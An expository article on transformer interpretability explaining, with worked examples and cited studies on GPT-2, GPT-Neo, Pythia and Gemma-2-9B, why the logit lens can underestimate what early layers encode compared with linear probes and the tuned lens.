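# Why the logit lens underestimates what early transformer layers encode about the answer to a question

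## What the logit lens reads and how it can miss an answer

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that compute each prediction in a sequence of layers, often several dozen, and convert only the last layer's result into text. The logit lens takes the model's internal state after an earlier layer and feeds it directly to the output step. This produces a ranking of words, which researchers interpret as the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Comparing these rankings across layers gives an estimate of how deep in the network the answer to a question first appears.

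The logit lens can give too late an estimate of the layer where the answer first appears. An early layer may already encode the answer in a form that a simple trained classifier can recover, while the logit lens shows a wrong answer or gibberish. The reason is mostly linear algebra, starting with what the output step does.

### From a vector to token scores

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has stored for that vocabulary item, and each layer then adds its output to it.

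A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If $u_k$ is the total that layer $k$ adds, the residual stream after that layer is $h_k = h_{k-1} + u_k$.

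After the last layer, $L$, the model turns $h_L$ into a prediction in three steps. First, a final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. Second, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, by multiplying the normalized vector entry by entry with that token's row of the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, and adding up the products. Third, softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. When the prompt is a question, the relevant position is the prompt's last token, because the model predicts the first token of its answer there.

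In symbols, with the final state split at an arbitrary earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + u_{\ell+2} + \dots + u_L$$

The logit lens keeps $h_\ell$ and drops everything after it:

$$\text{lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) described the logit lens as setting the updates from all later layers to zero in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

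Setting the later layers' updates to zero would be harmless if they only sharpened a guess that was already in place, but an update can also work out something new or rewrite what the vector already holds along directions that the unembedding matrix reads. Zeroing the updates removes both, so when the lens shows nothing at layer 10, the model may not have worked out the answer yet, or the vector may already hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't read.

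### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest version has 48 layers, represents each position with 1,600 numbers, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist ran part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract through it and printed the top-ranked token at every second layer.

The readouts made more sense than one might expect, although the very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as the token "Garland" where it didn't fit the context. Later layers gave words of the right type, and from around the middle of the network the readout was a fairly good guess, which the remaining layers refined. After "an aut", for instance, the top token was first "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive", the correct ending.

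nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vector at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the logit lens's output meaningless. Two things discourage this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the coordinates stay the same by default, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither prevents a layer from changing coordinates when doing so is useful.

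Two results from the early layers puzzled nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens before the first layer should more or less return the input token. After one layer, the input was no longer visible in the readout, which was already closer to the final prediction than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual crossover somewhere in the middle. An addendum prompted by readers' comments qualified the finding. The jump was smaller when measured from the input side, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, with rare words better preserved than common ones.

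The other puzzle was a short text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The second time, GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", yet the lens gave the word a poor rank until the last layers. The word may have been absent from that position until a late attention layer copied it from earlier in the text, or it may have been there much sooner in a form the lens could not detect. nostalgebraist suspected that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them, but the lens alone could not show which explanation was right. One commenter proposed a better test, in which a linear model is trained to recover the input token from each layer's vector and then checked for whether it relies on directions to which the output matrix gives little weight.

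### Why an early layer need not match the output

The training objective scores only the final prediction, so early layers don't have to represent information in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likewise observed that an image classifier's training objective applies directly to the last layer, and that any structure in earlier layers is a by-product.

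Each intermediate layer also reads the residual stream through its own weight matrices, so layer 5 can write along a direction that layer 30 reads but that barely affects the logits $W_U$ produces. The residual stream seems to have plenty of room for such directions. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to token embeddings and unembeddings. In models with a wide residual stream, both occupied a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, leaving the rest free for layers to store information.

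The lens therefore assumes that the intermediate state is in the format the output layer expects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, called this requirement the method's critical limitation, because the state may be organised very differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, describes the assumption as all layers sharing the same coordinates. Two later methods try to avoid this assumption. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens corrects the readout with average derivatives. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) states that the logit lens can underestimate what early layers encode because of a mismatch with the final unembedding. "Readout mismatch" here means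 the difference between the way a layer stores information and the form that $W_U$ reads.

### One direction against all of them

Detecting a readout mismatch takes an instrument that does not share the lens's assumption. The usual one is a probing classifier, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defined as a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's representations. In a linear probe the classifier has the simplest useful form. Alain and Bengio wrote it as

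$$\text{probe}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the layer's vector and the weights $W$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples. The model itself stays frozen; Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. The experimenter then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. If it does well there, the property is linearly decodable from that layer.

Now take a question with two possible answers, the tokens A and B, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are $w_A$ and $w_B$. The lens ranks A above B when

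$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) > 0$$

and a linear probe picks A when

$$v \cdot h_\ell + b > 0$$

The two rules have nearly the same form, but $v$ and $b$ can take whatever values fit the training examples, while $w_A - w_B$ is a single direction fixed by the model's final weights before layer $\ell$ is examined. With four answers, the lens uses three independent differences of this kind, all fixed in the same way.

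The lens is therefore a special case of a linear readout, so if it separates right from wrong answers at some layer, a linear readout exists there. When the lens fails, only one of infinitely many directions has been ruled out, and another may still separate them. Kongmanee (2025) states in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that poor lens performance at a layer does not mean that the correct answers are undecodable there. Kongmanee used the lens on questions about a set of documents and found that the correct token typically reached first place in the middle or later layers. The answer was thus linearly decodable by that depth, and possibly much earlier.

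The lens should count as successful only if its accuracy is above chance over a balanced set of questions, because it can be right by accident on a single prompt, and a lens that always ranks A first will be right half the time.

In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or 0.025. If an early layer stored the answer along a direction unrelated to the lens's fixed direction, $w_A - w_B$, the lens would pick up around a fortieth of the separation between the two cases, and ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide that. In a real model, the pressures nostalgebraist described should pull the two directions closer together, but their alignment needs to be measured at each layer rather than assumed.

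Comparing only A with B also favors the lens, because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. In the full ranking, some unrelated token may well score above both. The lens's complete output still contains the information, however. GPT-2 has far more logits than it has numbers in its vector, so the 50,257 scores will normally determine the normalized state, and one could in principle train a probe on them. In practice, people look at the top few tokens or at the tokens that name the answers, and the stored answer may not be detectable there.

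### A model with three numbers

As a small example, suppose the residual stream has three numbers at each position, and the answer to every question is A or B, each correct half the time. The unembedding row for A is (1, 0, 0) and the row for B is (−1, 0, 0). After an early layer, the state at the final position is (0.1, 2, 1) when A is right and (0.1, −2, 1) when B is right.

The lens gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of −0.1, whichever answer is correct, so it always picks A and is right 50% of the time. A probe that uses the second coordinate, picking A when it is positive and B when it is negative, is right 100% of the time. The lens misses the difference between the two states because that difference, (0, 4, 0), is perpendicular to the direction the lens reads, (2, 0, 0).

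If the next layer only adds the second coordinate to the first, the states become (2.1, 2, 1) and (−1.9, −2, 1), and the lens now gives the right answer every time.

| State | Right answer | Lens: score of A minus score of B | Probe: second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, (0.1, 2, 1) | A | 0.2 | 2 |
| Early, (0.1, −2, 1) | B | 0.2 | −2 |
| Later, (2.1, 2, 1) | A | 4.2 | 2 |
| Later, (−1.9, −2, 1) | B | −3.8 | −2 |

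The answer was already present before the later layer, which copied a number from one place to another. The probe's accuracy therefore did not change at that layer, but the lens's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Someone who plotted lens accuracy against depth might conclude that the model computed the answer there.

Real early layers are rarely this simple. The direction that stores the answer usually overlaps somewhat with the direction the lens reads. The lens's accuracy then falls between chance and the probe's accuracy, depending on the angle between the two directions and how noisy the states are.

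The calculation so far omits the final normalization. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes as dividing a vector by the root mean square of its entries, without subtracting their mean. For both early states that divisor is $\sqrt{(0.01 + 4 + 1)/3}$, about 1.29, so the first coordinate shrinks from 0.1 to 0.077 in both. Softmax over the two answers then gives A a probability of 54% on every question, compared with 55% without the division. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so RMSNorm can change the probabilities of A and B but not which is higher. The learned gain that follows, one multiplier per coordinate, is the same for every input, so it is equivalent to a fixed change to the rows of $W_U$. The lens still picks the same answer for both states and scores 50%.

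LayerNorm, the older method, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains. In this example, the average depends on the second coordinate, so subtracting it carries information about the answer into the first. The average is 1.03 when A is right and −0.3 when B is right, so the first coordinate becomes −0.93 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The lens is therefore wrong every time, though with only two possible answers, reversing its labels would make it right every time.

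The argument still holds, because subtracting the average is itself a linear operation. It replaces the lens direction (2, 0, 0) with another fixed direction, (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), which happens to overlap with the stored answer. The lens fails again if the answer is stored in a way that doesn't change the average. For example, we can add a fourth number to the state, equal to minus the second, and extend the two unembedding rows with a zero. The early states are then (0.1, 2, 1, −2) and (0.1, −2, 1, 2). Both have an average of 0.275 and a centered first coordinate of −0.175, so the lens outputs B every time. It scores 50% again, while a probe on the second coordinate still scores 100%.

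### Decodable, readable by the output, used

In the three-number model, the early layer encodes the answer, but the unembedding matrix cannot decode it there. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the lens's shows whether the model uses the answer. If we remove the layer that copies the second coordinate into the first and leave the early states unchanged, the probe still scores 100% and the lens still scores 50%, but the model's final answers are no better than chance because nothing after the early layer uses the answer encoded there.

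An answer may be decodable from a layer, it may be in the form the output layer reads, and the model may use it. These three properties don't always occur together, so each needs its own kind of evidence.

A probe measures decodability, with some qualifications. Its accuracy depends on both the representation and the labels, and it can be high for uninteresting reasons. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may rely on a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest. Experimenters guard against the probe learning the task itself by also training it on arbitrary control labels.

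A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that a layer lacks the answer. Suppose A is right whenever the second and third coordinates have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right, though an MLP layer in the model could handle all four. A linear probe's accuracy depends on how the information is encoded as well as on whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger in time to run.

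The answer may also simply be absent from the early layers. In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, no layer can contain information about the image that the layer before it lacked. But a single position in a transformer can gain information at any depth, because attention can bring it in from other tokens. If the probe and the lens both perform at chance in the early layers and improve together later, the answer probably arrived late, and readout mismatch isn't needed to explain the lens's early failure. A probe that improves several layers before the lens suggests a mismatch.

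The logit lens tests only whether information is in the format that the output layer reads, and even a clear positive result has limits. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

To find out whether the model uses an answer, an experimenter has to interfere with it. Barez and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. Amnesic probing takes the direction $v$ that a probe has found and removes it from the state:

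$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

With $v$ = (0, 1, 0), both early states in the three-number model become (0.1, 0, 1). This lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% in the model with the copying layer, which shows that it was relying on the second coordinate, but changes nothing in the model without that layer. The other technique, activation patching, inserts the relevant component from one run of the model into another. Replacing 2 with −2 in the state (0.1, 2, 1) switches the answer from A to B in the model with the copying layer.

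These tests also have weaknesses. If a model holds a second copy of the answer elsewhere, erasing one copy changes little even though the model was using it. Erasure can also damage other information that shares the direction, which makes a drop in accuracy weaker evidence that the model was using the answer.

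## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT: a trained correction for each layer

nostalgebraist developed the logit lens on GPT-2, which turned out to suit it unusually well. A year later nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built as an open replication of GPT-3, and could extract little of use. Belrose and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this failure, on several families of models with up to 20 billion parameters. They also proposed a repair, the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's state before decoding it. With the correction, plausible predictions appear many layers earlier, and it is tempting to conclude that the early layers held the answer all along. That conclusion needs checking, because part of the improvement has nothing to do with the question in the prompt.

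### What the raw lens returns

GPT-Neo-2.7B has 32 layers. When Belrose and colleagues gave it part of the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens produced no interpretable prediction before layer 21. This was with an extended version of the lens that nostalgebraist had devised for GPT-Neo. It runs the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding, so it skips only the layers in between:

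$$\text{lens}^{\text{ext}}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $F_L(h_\ell)$ is what the last layer adds when it receives $h_\ell$ directly.

The lens failed differently in BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token. For example, after "The capital of France is", the lens would return "is". Both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector that enters the first layer resembles the input token's row of $W_U$. As long as that vector dominates the residual stream, the lens mostly returns the input token, whatever else the layers have added.

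### A fixed preference for certain tokens

A lens can match the final layer badly because the state carries little information about what comes next. It can also match badly because it favours certain tokens whatever the prompt is. To isolate the second fault, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over a large body of text, did the same for the final layer, and compared the two averages. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

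$$D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

where $\bar p(v)$ is the final layer's average probability for token $v$ and $\bar q_\ell(v)$ is the lens's average at layer $\ell$. A lens with no information about the prompt could still score zero, by giving every token its average probability every time.

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probabilities are too low by a factor of 16, as a geometric mean across tokens weighted by how often the final layer predicts each one. By the same measure, the final layers of two models from EleutherAI's Pythia suite differed by 0.0068 bits, though one model is 75 times the size of the other.

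This bias is so large that one can predict much of the change in the lens's outputs across layers without looking at the prompt, since the tokens that the lens underrates must gain probability by the last layer. Researchers often read these outputs as a guess that improves with evidence, but Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction.

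### Offset, scale and direction

Belrose and colleagues use "representational drift" to mean the change in a feature's representation from layer to layer. In the three-number model above, the state differed from the output format only in direction. Real states can also differ in scale or by an offset.

An offset arises when the later layers' updates have a nonzero average across prompts. The output step is trained on states that include this average. The logit lens leaves out the later updates, and this average with them, so $W_U$ is applied to vectors unlike its usual inputs.

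The logit lens gets the scale wrong when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest at some depths. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such outliers. A large outlier causes the final normalization to shrink all the other coordinates. If 5,119 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the root mean square is about 14, so after normalization the ordinary coordinates contribute about a fourteenth of what they would without the outlier.

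Belrose and colleagues looked for changes of direction by comparing covariance matrices, which record how a layer's coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, after they removed the two outliers, the matrices were steadily less alike the further apart the layers were. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. This is a particular problem for the logit lens, because $W_U$ matches the last layer's format.

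### Why GPT-2 fares better

GPT-2's intermediate states stay closer to the format of its last layer. It is less clear why training produced this in GPT-2 but not in GPT-Neo, which has a very similar design.

GPT-2's shared embedding matrix makes the network start and finish in the same coordinates, but this can't by itself explain why the logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which also shares its matrix. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that sharing may even make early layers harder to decode. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model trained once with a shared matrix and once with separate ones, and measured how far each layer's prediction remained from the final one after a tuned-lens correction. At the input, the distance was about 9.2 bits with the shared matrix and about 7.0 with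 separate matrices. They attribute this to the output side dominating the shared matrix early in training, which leaves the first layers with input vectors better suited to output than to input.

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the corresponding figure was about 17 bits, compared with 7 for the similar Pythia-2.8B, which has separate matrices. Giving all 50,257 tokens equal probability would score at most 15.6 bits, so the GPT-Neo correction did worse than a uniform guess. Some of the 17 bits is probably due to difficulty in training the correction, and not only to what the layer contains.

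An offset shared by all token embeddings may be part of the reason the logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo. In the family's smallest model, this shared vector accounts for nearly all of the average embedding's length. The lens therefore tends to return whichever token has the longest vector when applied to the embeddings, whereas in GPT-2 it returns the input token.

Some of what looks like early prediction in GPT-2 is a preference for common words built into the output step. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the fixed amount that this step adds to each token's score on every prompt. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, that amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common words tend to get a larger boost. Removing it worsened the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

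### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens adds one step to the logit lens. It multiplies the state by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$, then applies the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix as before:

$$\text{tuned}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant $b_\ell$ can restore a missing offset. The matrix $A_\ell$ can rescale coordinates and map one direction to another, so it could fix the three-number model by copying the second coordinate into the first. Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator, and each layer has its own.

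To train a translator, they freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final prediction $p$ to the tuned lens's prediction $q_\ell$ at the same position:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

The translator is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the translator for learning things the model has not learned. Training does reward it for anticipating the output, so a tuned lens can skip the intermediate steps of a computation.

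Each translator starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Because the lens keeps the model's own $W_U$, each translator for GPT-Neo-2.7B has about 6.6 million parameters, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 129 million. Belrose and colleagues also trained new unembedding matrices, but these needed more data and were often less accurate.

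The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case. Perplexity measures how poorly a prediction anticipates the real next token, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also had far smaller bias than the logit lens. In BLOOM-560M, the tuned lens did better whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer.

The improvement extends to GPT-2. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, measured how often each lens ranked the right token first in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. At layer 0, the rate was 3.0% for the logit lens and 9.0% for the tuned lens. At layer 5, the rates were 8.6% and 16.2%, and at the last layer they were equal. A trained correction therefore roughly doubles accuracy halfway through the model, even in the model that suits the logit lens best.

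Translators also transfer between layers as expected from drift. When Belrose and colleagues applied a Pythia 12B translator to a layer it was not trained on, the loss was small for nearby layers and grew as the two layers' covariance matrices became less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78).

### Does the model use the same directions?

A trained correction might pick up features that predict the output but that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing directions from the residual stream. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average over the data. Setting it to zero could have given the model a state unlike those it normally processes,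 making a constant component look important even if it carried no information.

They then removed the same directions from the model's own state and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. But layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through this 24-layer model, so this result is weak evidence about early layers.

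In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to the same change in the state. In Pythia-160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text. The outputs of the lens and the model moved in more similar directions at later layers than at earlier ones, and the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer.

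### A circuit that appears six layers earlier

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, shows what the correction can reveal in a single prompt. The purpose-built model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and Oskin restricted its internal units to values between 0 and 1 so that each would act as a readable detector. In the middle layers, the raw lens decoded with an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a trained linear lens.

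The model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin decoded what each layer adds to the residual stream. The words involved in getting from "best" to "worst" appear only at layers 9 to 11 under the raw lens, but from layer 3 under the tuned lens, which places "worst" among the top five tokens of that layer's MLP output. At layer 5, the MLP's top token is "opposite", and an attention head's output decodes to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", words that tend to follow a superlative. "Worst" ranks first only in the last three layers.

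These specific words fit the sentence, and a general preference for common tokens would not produce them. But the evidence comes from one famous phrase in one small and unusual model. At layer 3, "worst" comes fifth, behind "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". The comparison also changes the position as well as the lens. The raw readouts all come from the final position, while Oskin took each tuned readout from whichever position was most relevant to the task. The attention readout at layer 5 comes from the word "of", so the choice of position may partly explain its earlier appearance.

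*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the much broader conclusion from the tuned lens that factual information often emerges far earlier in a network than the logit lens suggests. This follows only if the tuned lens's better early predictions depend on the prompt.

### What a constant vector can predict

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues) compares the logit lens with a tuned lens trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model from Anthropic. From layer 0 to layer 33, roughly the first third of the model, the two lenses almost never agreed on the top token. Yet the directions they read for each vocabulary token were nearly the same, with an average cosine of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the constant vector $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens, the difference between the two lenses' predictions almost vanished. The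 tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt, and the matrix $A_\ell$ contributed very little.

It may seem odd that a constant can improve predictions so much. Suppose a lens ignores the prompt entirely and always outputs the same distribution $q$. Its average training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

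The first part measures how much the model's predictions vary from prompt to prompt, and it does not depend on $q$. The second is the token bias from earlier in this section, and it is zero when $q$ equals the average prediction $\bar p$. In a well-trained model, $\bar p$ is close to the frequency of each token in text. A lens can therefore improve during training by learning how common each token is, even if the layer contains nothing about the prompt.

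For example, suppose two questions are equally common, and the answer to one is Paris and to the other Rome. For each question, the model has a 60% probability of starting its reply with "the" and a 40% probability of starting with the city's name. If the logit lens gives the same output for both questions at some early layer, the tuned lens corrects only the average across the two.

| Prediction | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
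|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first question | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Final layer, second question | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Logit lens, both questions | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Tuned lens, both questions | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The KL divergence from the final prediction falls from 1.48 bits to 0.40, and perplexity falls from 5.5 to 2.6. The tuned lens is much better by either measure, but it still gives Paris and Rome equal probability on both questions. Detecting an answer requires checking whether the readout differs between questions with different answers.

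A tuned lens could also pass both causal tests above even if its lower perplexity came from a constant inside the lens. Setting a direction to its average value, or swapping in its value from another text, changes only the part of the state that varies between prompts and leaves that constant as it was.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025) used the translators that Belrose and colleagues had released and found the same preference for common words in open-weight models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time. Only 33% of the model's final predictions were among those ten, and later layers changed about 80% of the early predictions.

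Gupta and colleagues argue that these guesses reflect what the early layers contain and are not a product of the lens. They point out that the tuned lens's average probability for each token matches the final layer's, but the best constant would also produce this, so the match doesn't favor either explanation. In a stronger test, they retrained the lens with the weight of the word "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. A constant fitted to other common words might also raise the probability of "the", if their rows in $W_U$ point in similar directions. But even if Gupta and colleagues are right, the early layers would be encoding a guess based on word frequency, not the answer to a particular question.

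The constant-vector finding is also compatible with early layers encoding the answer. The translator has to match predictions over all kinds of text, and a direction that separates the answers to one type of question contributes very little to the overall match. The matrix may also have stayed close to the identity partly because it started there, if Gurnee and colleagues followed the original recipe. Adding a constant can even make an encoded answer readable. If a coordinate that the lens uses is 3.1 when A is right and 2.9 when B is right, the raw lens may pick A every time, and subtracting 3 makes it right every time. This works only because the state already differs between the two cases, since applying the same constant to both can't create a difference.

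Some tuned-lens results meet this stricter standard. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models a sentence-comparison task preceded by examples with wrong labels. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer, perhaps because the later layers copied the wrong labels. Accuracy above chance on this task requires information about the sentences. A fixed preference among the labels is an unlikely explanation because the test adjusts for it.

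They also measured, for each question, the layer after which Pythia 12B's top prediction stops changing and how late in training the model settled on that prediction. The two were more strongly correlated under the tuned lens than under the logit lens in 8 of 11 tasks. On one task, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the rank correlation was 0.409 with the tuned lens and −0.099 with the logit lens. So the logit lens can give the wrong ranking of questions by how many layers they need, as well as the wrong number of layers.

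### When the uncorrected lens is the better choice

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used the original logit lens although they knew of the tuned lens. They wanted to measure how close each layer's state is to one from which the model could output the answer directly. A tuned lens is unsuitable for this because it compensates for the work of later layers. If it decodes the answer at layer 10, the answer may already be in the output format, or the trained translator may have done the conversion that layers 11 to 30 would otherwise do. The original lens has no trained parts and applies the same test at every depth.

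Their test used short family stories. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relationship to Michael, which should be "daughter". Each story in the main analysis contained a chain of two to ten relationships, and the answer was always one of fourteen words. In models from 120 million to 14 billion parameters, the raw lens began to give these fourteen words a very high combined probability around two-thirds of the way through the network. In some of the larger models, accuracy on short chains started to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. These raw-lens results show when an answer becomes ready for output, but earlier layers may already have encoded it.

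Readiness can also be temporary. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, the raw lens reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers, but the model's final output was right only 10% of the time. Often the model produced a blank line to fill in instead of the answer. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly due to the prompt format, since the model's later training had prepared it for a different one.

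The researchers used activation patching, which doesn't depend on the output format, to find out when information reaches the final position. They changed one relationship in a story, restored the original state at a single layer and position, and checked whether the original prediction came back.

The raw lens is still an imperfect measure of readiness, because a missing offset registers as distance from the output even when the later layers add the same offset to every prompt. Curth and colleagues also report a readout that compares only the fourteen family words. This excludes unrelated tokens, but a fixed preference for "brother" over "niece" would still affect it.

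## Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice analogies: a probe against the logit lens

Unlike a tuned lens, which trains on all kinds of text, a linear probe can train on one kind of question. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi and colleagues compared a probe with the logit lens on analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The probe's probability for the correct answer typically rose at an earlier layer than the logit lens's. Readout mismatch would produce this pattern, but the two probabilities are on different scales, so the probe's lead is hard to interpret.

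### The questions

An analogy question gives a pair of terms and asks which other pair has the same relation. In an example from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ekar_english* (2022), the pair is "plant:coal", and the options are:

- A: white wine:aged vinegar
- B: starch:corn
- C: milk:yogurt
- D: pickled cabbage:cabbage

The answer is C, because plants are the raw material of coal and milk is the raw material of yogurt. B and D also pair a raw material with a product, but in the reverse order. The link in A is only that people brew both.

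The question comes from E-KAR, a benchmark that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) built from China's civil service exams. The English version has 1,251 translated questions with four options each, and about 40% use three terms instead of two. Students scored 77.8% on a sample, while the best language model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned scored 46.7% in English. They also tried fixed word vectors, choosing the option where the differences between the terms' vectors best matched those in the question. This scored between 25.6% and 28.2%, while guessing would score 25%. A probe that did much better than that on new questions would need more than simple similarities between word vectors.

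Minegishi and colleagues used 868 E-KAR questions, but their main task for language models uses symbols instead of words. In one prompt, relation *a* links entity 1 to entity 2, and relation *b* links entity 1 to entity 3. In a second group, *a* links entity 6 to entity 4, and *b* links entity 6 to entity 7. The model is told that 1 corresponds to 6 and must find what 3 corresponds to. The answer is 7, to which the smaller Gemma-2-2B assigned a probability of 0.74. If the groups were numbered 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, the model could answer by adding three, so they scrambled the numbers.

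### What the two readouts showed

Minegishi and colleagues tracked the analogy through the layers by measuring Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of corresponding items, such as entities 3 and 7. The energy is low when these vectors are similar.

On E-KAR, the energy between the original pair and the correct option fell with depth in Gemma-2-9B. The logit lens's probability for the correct option rose afterwards, in the later layers. The lens alone cannot show whether the answer formed in those layers or only became readable there.

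Minegishi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's vectors to predict the correct option, and tracked the probability it gave that option. Both the probe and the logit lens improved as the energy fell, and the probe was typically ahead. They attribute the lens's weaker performance to readout mismatch, and conclude that the analogy becomes more linearly decodable as the energy falls.

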